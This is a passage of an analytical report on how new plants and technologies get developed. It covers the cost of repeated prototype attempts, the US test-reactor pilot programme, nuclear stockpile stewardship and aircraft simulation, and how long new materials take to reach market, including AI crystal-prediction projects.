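| Expected cost if each attempt cost half as much | $150 million | $3 billion |
| Expected cost with a perfect design (*p* = 1) | $60 million | $3 billion |

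The prototype is much more likely to fail than the plant, but getting it right costs much less. Even a perfect design would save only $240 million on the prototype, so a company should not spend more than that on perfecting it. On the plant, a perfect design would save $3 billion and, on average, five years. A $500 million programme of studies and pilot plants that raised the plant's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75 would save $2 billion, but the same programme would cost more than it could save on the prototype.

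Each attempt also incurs wages. If the prototype's team costs $20 million a month and an attempt takes three months, wages add $60 million to each attempt and double the expected total to $600 million. Halving the time per attempt would then save as much as halving the cost of the hardware.

Averages also leave out the risk of running out of money. The prototype has an 11 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. A company that can afford only one $3 billion plant has a 50 per cent chance of losing its money, even though two attempts are enough on average. But an owner can often repair a failed plant for much less than the price of a new one, so the $6 billion average is probably too high.

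The model's least realistic assumption is that attempts are independent. Suppose each failure teaches the engineers enough to raise the prototype's chance of success by 0.2, so that a fifth attempt would be certain to work. The expected number of attempts would then fall from 5 to 2.5, and the expected cost from $300 million to about $150 million. Starship's record fits this pattern, since every failure came at the start of a version. If the failures had been equally likely to occur anywhere within each version, the chance of this order would be 1 in 150.

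Failures can also be a sign that a process will never work. If a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its process is workable, and a workable process would succeed on one attempt in five, five failures in a row should lower its confidence to about 25 per cent. By then the company may have spent $300 million, far more than it would have cost to rule the process out by calculation.

### The American reactor pilot programme

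In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to get at least three new test reactors to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the Department chose eleven projects from ten companies. The companies pay all the costs.

| Reactor | Company | First criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June 2026 |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June 2026 |
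| Unity | Deployable Energy | June 2026 |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July 2026 |
| Groves-1 | Oklo | August 2026 |

The Department of Energy (2026) announced that four reactors had beaten the deadline. But according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026), the department had earlier described the goal as three reactors outside the national laboratories. Mark-0 and Aalo-X are both at Idaho National Laboratory, so at most two of the four met that description. Deployable Energy was also not among the ten companies originally selected.

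The programme does show that American companies can build a small test reactor quickly. Aalo went from breaking ground to criticality in eight months, and Oklo took less than a year (Oklo, 2026). They were fast partly because the Department authorised the reactors itself, after what NPR's *A startup wants to build a massive nuclear-powered data center* (2026) calls a "quiet overhaul" of its internal safety rules. Commercial plants still need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

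Criticality is also an easier test than it sounds. At least three of the four reactors that met the deadline did so at "zero power", producing almost no heat. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026) explains that such a test checks the physics models, the arrangement of the core and the control rods, but does not need flowing coolant. It therefore cannot show whether the cooling works, how the materials age or what the electricity will cost. Valar made the same distinction in a statement quoted in POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026): "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering." Valar had originally aimed to produce power by 4 July.

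Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, said that the hardest problem in nuclear power "was never the physics". The causes of past overruns, such as unfinished designs and slow work on site, support that view. But if Arafat is right, a successful physics test is weak evidence that a commercial plant will be affordable. The eight-month construction time is more relevant, though a test reactor needs far less equipment than a power station. American commercial plants became more expensive even though the Idaho laboratory ran about fifty reactors in the twentieth century.

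Valar now plans about 456 reactors in Utah, with a total output of 9.6 gigawatts and the first due in 2028. Each would produce about 21 megawatts, over 200 times the initial test power of Ward 250. A year of running at full power, with audited costs, would be better evidence. Antares expects to start producing electricity by late 2027, according to AP's *Energy Department says advanced nuclear reactor first to reach critical milestone* (2026).

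### Which process plants suit this method

Hardware-rich development works only if units are cheap, failures come quickly and have identifiable causes, and people can tolerate the harm. SpaceX's test flights carried no crew, but explosions in 2025 dropped wreckage on the Atlantic, as KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026) notes. The table applies the three conditions to equipment from earlier sections.

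| Equipment | Cheap to repeat? | Quick, clear failures? | Tolerable harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-plant for liquids and gases | Yes | Yes, except for slow decay | Usually |
| One full-size tube of a multi-tubular reactor | Yes | Yes, except for slow decay | Usually |
| One full-size bale line | Fairly | Yes | Yes |
| Alloy sample for a steam generator | Yes | No, cracks can take decades | Yes, in a laboratory |
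| Whole coal gasification plant | No | No, one fault can hide others | Only with strict precautions |
| Large power reactor | No | No | No |

Few complete commercial plants meet all three conditions. The main exceptions are plants made of many small identical units, such as electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The owner can replace one unit with a new version while the rest keep running, and loses little if the new unit fails.

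A company with a large plant can still use rapid building and testing on the riskiest piece of equipment. Suppose a new feeder for the $3 billion plant costs $30 million to build and test at full size, and each version has a one in five chance of working. A working feeder would then cost $150 million on average. If it raised the plant's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75, it would cut the expected cost of a working plant by $2 billion. But the feeder would not run with the rest of the plant until start-up, so testing it alone would not reveal impurities that build up in a recycle loop or faults that spread through a shared steam system.

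## Where has simulation replaced physical tests?

Engineers can try to replace some tests with simulation when prototypes are too expensive or dangerous to break. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without exploding one since 1992, and aircraft makers now compare most of their wing shapes on computers. Both still run physical tests, but far fewer of the most expensive kind.

### Verification and validation

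Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, while validation compares its answers with measurements.

A common way to verify a program is to repeat a calculation with smaller cells. Suppose a program calculates the drag on a wing as 112 units. Halving the width of the cells changes the result to 106, and halving it again changes the result to 104.5. The second change is a quarter of the first. If that pattern continues, the remaining changes add up to 0.5 and the answer settles at 104. If each halving should, in theory, cut the change to a quarter, the program is probably solving its equations properly.

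Suppose a wind tunnel then measures 110. Using smaller cells will not bring the result closer to 110, because the program already solves its equations accurately. Either the equations leave something out or the measurement is wrong.

A program can pass both checks and still fail under conditions that nobody has measured. For example, a standard correction for thin wings shows that a program that treats air as incompressible would underestimate lift by about 5 per cent at 30 per cent of the speed of sound, which is easy to mistake for ordinary scatter in the measurements. At 80 per cent of the speed of sound, it would underestimate lift by about 40 per cent. Engineers therefore trust a simulation most when the new case lies between cases they have already measured. A correct theory can work well outside that range too, but low-speed tests alone would not show whether the theory was correct.

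### What replaced nuclear explosions

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the United States conducted 1,054 explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. It has since observed a voluntary moratorium and replaced explosive tests with stockpile stewardship, a programme run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons.

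Before scientists rely on a computer program to judge a weapon, they can check whether it reproduces the measurements from the old test explosions, which are the programme's main validation data. The calculations run on supercomputers such as El Capitan, which has a peak speed of 1.8 quintillion calculations a second, according to the head of the NNSA (Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*).

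Experiments supply data that the old tests did not. In subcritical experiments, scientists study nuclear materials without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had conducted 34 of these by May 2024, and the NNSA planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, heats and compresses small fusion targets to conditions found in nuclear explosions. Williams reports that its record shot released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy. The energy released was about that of two kilograms of TNT, so these shots test the physics in the simulation programs and not a whole weapon.

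Engineers also keep testing the weapons' other parts. Sandia National Laboratories lists 32 flight tests of inert weapons carried by aircraft, submarines and land-based missiles. Williams told the Senate that the NNSA runs more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*).

The physical experiments cost more than the computing. For 2027 the NNSA requested $910 million for simulation and computing, $914 million for laser fusion and $1.5 billion for the programme that conducts most of the other physics experiments. The two experimental programmes together would cost more than two and a half times as much as the computing, although the $1.5 billion includes new facilities.

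Each year the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command assess whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether an explosive test would help resolve any problem. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, a Los Alamos document, traces this system to conditions that President Clinton announced in August 1995, when the United States was about to negotiate a test ban. In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators that the directors and the commander had again certified the stockpile as reliable.

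This is good evidence that experts are confident in their predictions, but weaker evidence that the predictions are right, because the United States has not exploded a complete weapon since 1992 to check them. The laboratories also receive much of the money for the programme they assess, so outside reviews matter.

### How plutonium ages

The best-known outside reviews concern pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Only about 0.14 per cent of plutonium-239 decays in fifty years, but each decay damages the crystal around it, which could gradually change how the metal behaves.

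Scientists judge the effect of ageing by the ratio of a device's margin to its uncertainty. The margin is how far the device's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs. Suppose a machine must deliver 100 units and is expected to deliver 120, give or take 10. Its margin of 20 is twice its uncertainty. If ageing reduces the expected output to 112, and doubts about ageing raise the uncertainty to 12, the two become equal. The machine still works, but its owner has much less reason to rely on it. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) notes that this ratio was relatively high for some American weapons and relatively low for others.

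JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, has reviewed the evidence on plutonium several times. In 2006 it concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). In a 2019 letter, it saw no "impending issues for the stockpile" but urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible in case ageing turned out worse than expected (quoted in ExchangeMonitor, 2020).

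The latest review, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), reports that tests before 2010 had shown no degradation relevant to weapons. One reason is that atoms displaced by radiation settle back into place, which partly repairs the damage. After 2010, scientists began to see some effects in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. JASON says the changes are gradual and do not cast doubt on present performance.

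JASON is more cautious about the future. It says reliable prediction needs more experiments, and that computer models should be based on a scientific understanding of ageing. It warns against relying on statistical analyses of old data, especially when the original experiments were not designed to detect the effect being studied. This caution is reasonable, since the old explosive tests used much younger plutonium than the stockpile will eventually contain, so predicting how a pit will perform at 100 years old means going beyond the test record even if the design has not changed. JASON expects updated assessments by 2030, but the government has withheld JASON's full report, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the changes.

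### Could the laboratories certify a new design?

The difficulty is greater for a new design, because no past explosion has tested it. In the 2000s the NNSA proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was supposed to be safer and easier to maintain than existing weapons and to enter service without an explosive test. JASON reviewed the plan in 2007 and concluded that certification was "not yet assured", Arms Control Today reported.

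*JASON Questions RRW* (Lewis, 2007) reproduces the main recommendations. JASON wanted more non-nuclear experiments and a numerical measure of how closely the new design was connected to the old test data. It also wanted programs that could predict when a device would fail and where the simulation would stop being valid. The NNSA replied that JASON had said its approach could succeed with these improvements. The review listed what was missing but did not say that the laboratories could never supply it, so it is compatible with both the NNSA's reading and a more sceptical one. Congress later stopped funding the warhead, so nobody found out whether the approach would have succeeded.

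JASON had fewer doubts about older warhead designs. Kristensen and Oelrich report that in 2009 it found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had put the certification of existing warheads at greater risk.

The designers of the planned W93 warhead have avoided much of the problem by staying close to the range in which their simulations are best validated. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the design builds on previously tested nuclear components, with modern materials and manufacturing. Physics Today's *Take your pick: a new warhead or a new program of record* notes that many experts think a warhead with new nuclear components would need an underground test.

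Other weapons may soon depart further from tested designs. Williams says that the NNSA is studying several novel weapons and wants to demonstrate new systems within two years and have them ready for use within another two. The published plans do not show how far any of these would differ from tested designs.

### The dispute over resuming tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would not be nuclear explosions. In February 2026, however, the State Department accused China of secretly conducting a small nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reported that the United States was ready to respond with low-yield tests of its own.

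The evidence about China is disputed. The Hoover Institution reports that a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that day. According to the same report, an American official said it was almost certainly an explosion, with a yield of at least ten tons of TNT. The head of the organisation that runs the station said its data alone could not establish the cause. China denies the charge. In March, a State Department official said the US government had not decided how to test and did not rule out full underground explosions (The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*). The NNSA's budget request for 2027 had no line for nuclear testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026).

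Little of this dispute is about the quality of the simulations. Some outside experts want explosive tests of ageing weapons, but the Hoover Institution says no American official has argued that such tests are technically necessary. In May, Wright repeated that there was no technical need for them, but left open the possibility that the president might have other reasons.

The dispute does show how valuable the test records are. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that the United States has the most test data and better computers, so new American tests would give Russia and China an excuse to resume their own and catch up. China conducted only 45 tests before its moratorium. According to the Hoover Institution, the National Research Council found that explosions of one to 100 tons could partly validate a country's design programs. But a new type of strategic weapon outside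 the range of a country's past tests would probably need several much larger explosions. If that is right, computing power cannot fully replace the missing measurements, even for three countries with decades of experience.

### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

Aircraft makers can still test what they simulate, so their record is easier to judge. Boeing's engineers say they tested about 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only about 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009, because they had already used computer simulation to rule out most of the weaker shapes. Simulation probably doesn't account for all of the 86 per cent reduction, since the 787's designers also had measurements from every earlier Boeing airliner.

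Flow simulation works best in cruise, when air follows the surface of the wing smoothly, and much less well near stall, when the air breaks away into large eddies. *CFD Vision 2030 Study* (2014), which Jeffrey Slotnick and colleagues wrote for NASA, identified this weakness as a severe limit on the use of simulation in design.

Turbulence is hard to simulate mostly because its eddies range so widely in size. The methods that need the least computation calculate only the average flow and represent turbulence by formulas with constants tuned to measured flows. More accurate methods calculate some or all of the eddies directly, which takes more computation as the Reynolds number rises. In 2012 Haecheon Choi and Parviz Moin estimated how quickly the required number of grid points grows with the Reynolds number.

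| What the method calculates directly | Grid points if the Reynolds number rises tenfold |
|---|---|
| Every eddy | × 440 |
| Larger eddies, including those close to the surface | × 72 |
| Larger eddies, but not those close to the surface | × 10 |

Only the last of these methods is becoming practical for a whole airliner. In a series of workshops, research groups from several countries calculate the lift of the same model aircraft with its flaps extended and compare their results with wind-tunnel measurements. At the fourth workshop, in 2022, simulations that calculated the larger eddies generally came closer to the measured lift near stall than those that averaged the turbulence. For the fifth, in 2024, the organisers had groups add the slats, flaps and engine housing to a plain wing in stages, to find out where the errors began. Despite these improvements, a maker still has to measure an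 aircraft's stall speed in flight.

### Two wings that failed on the ground

Airliner wings must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. Makers normally demonstrate this by bending the wings of a full-size airframe. In a 1995 test, the wings of Boeing's 777 broke at 1.54 times the greatest expected load.

In a test in February 2006, the wing of an Airbus A380 broke at about 1.45 times the highest load expected in service, 3 per cent below the required 1.5 times. A prediction within 3 per cent is excellent for such a large structure, but Airbus had kept the wing as light as it could, with almost no margin above the requirement, so even a small error was enough to fail the test. Airbus used the test measurements to correct its model, added about 30 kg of reinforcement and showed by calculation that the stronger wing would pass. European regulators certified the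 aircraft that December without requiring Airbus to break another wing.

Boeing's 787 had a more serious fault. Its wings and body are mostly carbon-fibre composite, which no maker had used so extensively in a large airliner. During a bending test in 2009, at well below the required load, layers of the composite separated where the wings join the body. The stress was concentrated at the ends of the stiffeners that run along the wing, and Boeing's model had not predicted the damage. The company announced the problem in June, days before the planned first flight. Workers cut the stiffener ends to a new shape and added fasteners, and the aircraft first flew in December. Its wings passed the full load test in March 2010.

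Boeing could probably have found the fault earlier. A more detailed model of the stiffener ends might have shown the stress, but engineers would also have needed good data on when those layers of composite separate. A full-size test of the joint alone could have shown the stress and provided that data. In November 2008, Boeing had bent a large section of the wing until it broke, but that test did not reveal the problem.

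### Certification by analysis

Regulators accept some calculations in place of tests. American rules let an aircraft maker rely on structural analysis without testing only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, the maker has to test. The 787's joint is a good argument for this rule.

Since 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration has had a procedure for approving some aircraft seats from simulated crashes. The maker must first validate the simulation against real crash tests of similar seats, and can then use it for variants, such as a seat with a different cushion or a slightly wider frame.

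*A Guide for Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (2021), which Timothy Mauery and colleagues wrote for NASA, proposes extending this over about twenty years to flight tests of whole aircraft. Tests near stall and with ice on the wings would be especially useful to replace, because they are dangerous or depend on the weather, but they also involve the kind of airflow that programs predict least well. The first uses will most likely be for modified versions of existing aircraft, where the maker has flight data on the original.

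### Simulators that learn from data

A machine-learned simulator is a program trained on many past cases until it can estimate what comes next without solving the equations of motion at each step. Once trained, it can be extremely fast.

Weather forecasting has the strongest results. In 2023 Remi Lam, Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, while the leading conventional forecast needs a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate than that forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the European centre that produces the conventional forecast put its own machine-learning model into daily use alongside the physics-based one.

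Such models are less reliable for events unlike those in their training data. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above from a weather model's training data and retrained it. The model then forecast Category 5 storms as much weaker than they were. It did better when the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean, which suggests it could apply what it had learned from storms in other oceans. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues also reported in 2025 that the conventional European model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading machine-learned models.

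Claims about other fluid flows need more caution. In 2021 Dmitrii Kochkov, Jamie Smith and colleagues reported that a partly machine-learned program simulated two-dimensional turbulence 40 to 80 times faster than a conventional program of the same accuracy. But a speed-up depends on the program chosen for comparison. In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning beat conventional methods on equations for fluids and related problems, and found that 60 had compared it with a weak conventional method.

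Generating the training data also takes time, so engineers who train a model on 1,000 conventional simulations of a wing save time only if they want to examine many more than 1,000 shapes. Like the machine-learned crystal models, the trained model reproduces the errors of the calculations it learned from, such as a stall predicted at the wrong angle. And if those calculations cover only flight well below the speed of sound, they include no examples of the shock waves that form at higher speeds.

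### Why these fields could test less

Weapons laboratories and aircraft makers could cut back on physical tests because they already had many measurements. The laboratories had records of more than a thousand explosions, and the aircraft makers had decades of wind-tunnel and flight data. GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, also depended on decades of observations.

The measurements can come from a different product. Boeing's data on older, metal aircraft helped it predict the airflow over the 787, because air flows the same way around a wing of a given shape whether the wing is metal or composite. The data were much less help with composite joints. Similarly, designers of a new chemical plant can reuse existing data on water, steam and common gases, but someone still has to measure how a new catalyst or an unfamiliar powder behaves.

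## How long do new materials take to reach the market?

A new process may need a catalyst, membrane or alloy that nobody has made before, in which case the plant can't open until the material is ready. The usual estimate is 10 to 20 years from the laboratory to a new material's first use. Computers can now propose candidates far faster than chemists can make them, but most of the delay comes after that step.

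### Where the figure comes from

*Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), a White House policy paper from the National Science and Technology Council, says that new materials take 10 to 20 years to reach the market. The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* gives 15 to 20 years, compared with 2 to 5 years for a consumer product. Another National Academies review says that one material typically needs up to 25 years to replace another completely. It attributes this to industry's aversion to risk, since the enormous penalties for a failed material outweigh the rewards for a good one.

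These figures come mostly from case histories selected in hindsight. In 1995, for example, the metallurgist Thomas Eagar listed nine materials that had taken about twenty years. Such a list leaves out materials that reached the market quickly or never reached it. A 2016 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation*, found that nobody had measured the time consistently across materials and industries. The examples below range from 2 to 22 years.

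| Material | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium nitride for blue lights | First light-emitting device, 1971 | Bright blue lights on sale, 1993 | 22 |
| Lithium-ion battery | Rechargeable lithium cell, 1976 | On sale, 1991 | 15 |
| Tin–silver–copper solder | Invention, 1994 | Worldwide standard, 2006 | 12 |
| Aluminium–cerium casting alloys | Conception, 2014 | Commercial use, 2017 | 3 |
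| Neodymium magnets | Discovery, 1984 | Commercial production, 1986 | 2 |

The answer also depends on which end date is used. The lithium-ion battery took 15 years to go on sale, about 20 to become common in portable electronics, and longer to reach electric cars.

### Lithium-ion batteries and gallium nitride

In 1976 Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, described a rechargeable battery with a titanium disulphide cathode (positive electrode) and a lithium-metal anode (negative electrode). When the battery recharges, lithium can grow into needles called dendrites, which cause short circuits and fires. According to *History of the lithium-ion battery*, Exxon switched to an anode of lithium–aluminium alloy, which avoided dendrites but wore out sooner. Three more batteries with lithium-metal anodes failed after reaching the market.

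John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported a better cathode, lithium cobalt oxide, in 1980. In 1985 Akira Yoshino, at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, combined it with a carbon anode that contained no lithium metal. Sony began selling the first batteries of this type in 1991, eleven years after the cathode was reported. Developers lacked a safe anode to pair with the cathode for about half of that time, and spent the rest turning a prototype into a product.

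The hard part with gallium nitride was making good material repeatably. Researchers grew crystals in 1969 and made a faint light-emitting device two years later. But they had to grow them on sapphire, whose atoms are spaced differently, so the crystals were full of defects. In 1986 Hiroshi Amano and Isamu Akasaki solved this by first coating the sapphire with a thin layer of aluminium nitride.

An efficient light also needs a layer with a shortage of electrons. Researchers had been trying to make one by adding magnesium since the early 1970s, but the resulting layers barely conducted. In 1992 Shuji Nakamura, at the Japanese company Nichia, showed that hydrogen from the growth process was binding to the magnesium, and that heating the crystal drove the hydrogen out. Nichia was selling bright blue lights the next year. Physicists calculated this effect of hydrogen within a few years of the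 experiments, so modern computation could have saved time if someone had thought to include hydrogen.

### The Materials Genome Initiative

The United States started the Materials Genome Initiative in 2011 to develop and deploy new materials at least twice as fast, at a fraction of the cost. The National Science and Technology Council blamed slow development partly on trial and error, and partly on separate teams passing a material from one stage to the next with little feedback. It wanted researchers to share data and software, replace some experiments with calculations, and check the calculations against measurements.

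One of the main tools is CALPHAD, a method for calculating which crystal phases form in an alloy. Researchers fit energy formulas to measurements on alloys of two or three elements. A program then combines the formulas to find which mixture of phases has the lowest total energy in an alloy of many elements. The National Academies call the method critical in universities and industry. They also credit open databases such as the Materials Project, which hold calculated properties of crystals.

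The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that the models could not connect events at very different scales. Atoms vibrate in picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but a user needs to know how a part will wear over years, and a year contains about 30 billion billion picoseconds. Long tests are therefore still necessary for slow damage such as stress corrosion.

Federal agencies had put more than $1 billion into the Materials Genome Initiative by 2023, according to the National Academies' *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023). This independent review of the National Science Foundation's part in the initiative praised the basic science, but said the goal of deploying materials in half the time had not yet been met. It recommended closer work with industry.

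Friedersdorf and Warren (2025), in *Accelerating Materials Innovation*, give a similar account from inside the initiative. Its greatest successes were with metals, for which theory and software were already mature, and with new materials close in composition to known ones. Even for metals, the necessary data often did not exist, and measuring them remained the critical bottleneck.

Nobody can say whether the initiative has halved the average time, because there was no agreed average to begin with. NIST's *Data Driven* says General Electric developed jet-engine alloys in nine years instead of the usual 15, and that the metals in Apple watches took about two years. The watch example is weak evidence for the new methods, since manufacturers can adopt an alloy quickly in consumer products without them. In 2015, Apple introduced a stiffer aluminium alloy a year after customers found they could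 bend the iPhone 6 by hand.

### A steel that reached service in under eight years

The best-documented success is Ferrium M54, a steel that the small American company QuesTek designed by computer. The US Navy's T-45 training aircraft use it in the hook shank, part of the assembly that catches a cable when the aircraft lands on a carrier. NIST's *Materials Innovation Case Study* divides the steel's history into four stages.

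| Stage | Years | Months | Main delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2007 | 8 | None listed |
| Development | 2007–09 | 28 | Waiting for outside companies to melt and process test batches |
| Manufacturing | 2010–14 | 54 | Finding money, collecting strength data, machining trouble |
| Deployment | 2014–15 | 16 | Coordinating suppliers for coating and assembly |

QuesTek chose the steel's composition within a year because it had its own database of steels and accompanying models. An independent supplier made the first ten-ton ingot the year after, according to CINDAS (2017), a publisher of materials data. The steel first flew in about September 2014, less than eight years after QuesTek's proposal.

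Qualification, which means proving that a material is reliably good enough, took up much of the manufacturing stage. Aircraft designers use a strength called the A-basis value, set so that they can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of the material is stronger. If engineers assume nothing about how strength varies, they need 299 samples to use the weakest one's strength as that value, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The samples must also come from different batches, and the official handbook required ten production lots of M54.

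QuesTek used a model and data from only three lots to predict the steel's strength. The prediction persuaded the Navy to pay for trial parts before the steel received handbook approval in December 2013. According to company slides from CHiMaD (2014), a materials research centre, the measured strengths agreed very well with the prediction. The model saved time by letting two stages overlap, but QuesTek still had to make and test the ten lots.

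The machining trouble was avoidable, because a trial on a fully hardened part would have shown the problem. A supplier had practised on M54 with a Rockwell C hardness of 40, but the real parts had a hardness of 54 and thin walls that vibrated.

The Department of Defense's *QuesTek Innovations Story* reports that M54 steel has twice the service life of more common steels and should save at least $3 million. But M54 was an easier case than most because it resembled earlier steels, existing forges could shape it, and the first production orders were for only 60 parts.

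### GNoME's predicted crystals

Researchers can predict that a compound is stable by calculating that no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has less energy. The lowest energies available at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull.

A prediction that a compound is stable can be wrong because another compound is missing from the database, even if every calculated energy is right. Suppose elements A and B each have an energy of zero, and the compound AB has an energy of −100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. A crystal of A₃B could separate into A and AB, with half its atoms in each, for an average of −50 meV per atom. If a program calculates −60 for A₃B, the compound is predicted to be stable by 10 meV per atom. But suppose the database is missing A₂B, which has an energy of −90. A₃B is then actually unstable, because it could separate into A and A₂B,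 with an average of −67.5.

In GNoME, a Google DeepMind project, a neural network estimated the energies of candidate crystals, and slower quantum calculations checked the promising ones. The project started from 48,000 known stable crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports 2.2 million new structures calculated to be stable against decomposing into previously known materials. About 381,000 of them were also stable against decomposing into the other new structures.

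A 2026 review, *From prediction to realization*, says that researchers have made only several hundred of the millions of structures AI has identified. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, looked for GNoME compounds that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. This finding counts against the claim to have discovered materials, but GNoME's list could still help chemists decide what to try.

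### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to make predicted compounds. They mix powders, heat them in a furnace and measure how the product scatters X-rays. A program identifies the crystals from the scattering pattern and, if the target is missing, chooses another recipe. In 2023 the laboratory reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

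Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought that about two thirds were probably known compounds in which two elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas the prediction had given each element its own positions. Other researchers had already reported most of the rest.

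In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team published *Author Correction* in *Nature*, with a corrected total of 36 successes from 57 targets. They confirmed the 36 by hand, judged four others inconclusive, and dropped a compound that had been in the program's training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

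The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the 36 compounds include partly disordered versions of the targets. The A-Lab showed that a robot laboratory can choose recipes and make many compounds quickly, but not that it had discovered 36 new materials. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis, but that is weaker confirmation than another laboratory making the same compounds.

### What happened when physicists tried 34 predictions

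In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds from three large databases by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Eight formed an ordered crystal at the intended composition. Six of these had a predicted stable structure, and two had a different one. Three of the eight had appeared in earlier publications, and only three were entirely new compounds.

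Disorder caused at least seven of the failures and perhaps ten. The energies in the databases are calculated at absolute zero, but heat favours disordered crystals, in which elements mix. If two equally common elements share a position, mixing lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per position, or about 76 meV at 1,000°C. The ordered crystal is then stable only if mixing would raise the energy by more than that. X-rays can't always show which form is present. Iron and cobalt scatter them so similarly that, in two samples, the signal of ordering would have been at most 0.04 per cent as strong as the main signal.

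The databases also disagreed. Of the 31 compounds in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three quick checks did well at separating the targets that formed from those that didn't. The researchers looked for a low predicted chance of disorder, an energy below the hull, and a structure that would not collapse when its atoms vibrated. Eight of the 11 targets that passed all three checks formed, while none of the other 23 did. However, the physicists chose these checks after seeing the results, so the checks need to be tested on new targets.

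Success rates in earlier experiments ranged from 0 of 15 to 15 of 16. The best result came from a well-understood family of compounds, and the targets that formed pure samples were predicted to be stable by at least 130 meV. This fits what Friedersdorf and Warren say about designing close to known materials.

### Which stages are faster now

The table separates what each project predicted from what happened afterwards.

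| Project | Predicted | Made | Confirmed by others | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | 2.2 million structures | Several hundred | Other groups made them | None reported in the paper |
| A-Lab | 57 targets | 36 | Identity reviewed, novelty disputed | None reported in the paper |
| Arc-melting test | 34 targets | 8, of which 3 were new compounds | Too recent | None reported in the paper |
| Ferrium M54 | One steel | Yes | Navy tests | Yes, in small numbers |

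Prediction has become faster, and robots can speed up individual experiments. But *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate at which people discover and make materials. One reason is that publications often leave out details a chemist needs to repeat a recipe.

New companies are trying to remove this bottleneck. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab, co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025 to build autonomous laboratories. These laboratories could supply some of the missing data by recording failed experiments as well as successful ones. The investment reflects what investors expect, but whether customers buy the materials will be a better test.

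Faster discovery alone would not have halved the time for M54. Its four stages add up to 106 months, and design and development took 36 of them. Even if a computer had finished both instantly, 70 months would have remained. Models were also used in the later stages to improve the forging and to help persuade the Navy to start early, but the company still had to find money, book time at busy factories and test real batches.

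A customer with an urgent need can shorten those stages without better computers. In the 1980s, neodymium magnets went from discovery to commercial production in two years. Manufacturers already wanted a replacement for magnets made with cobalt, which was scarce.

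## Could a superintelligence design a new process that works the first time?

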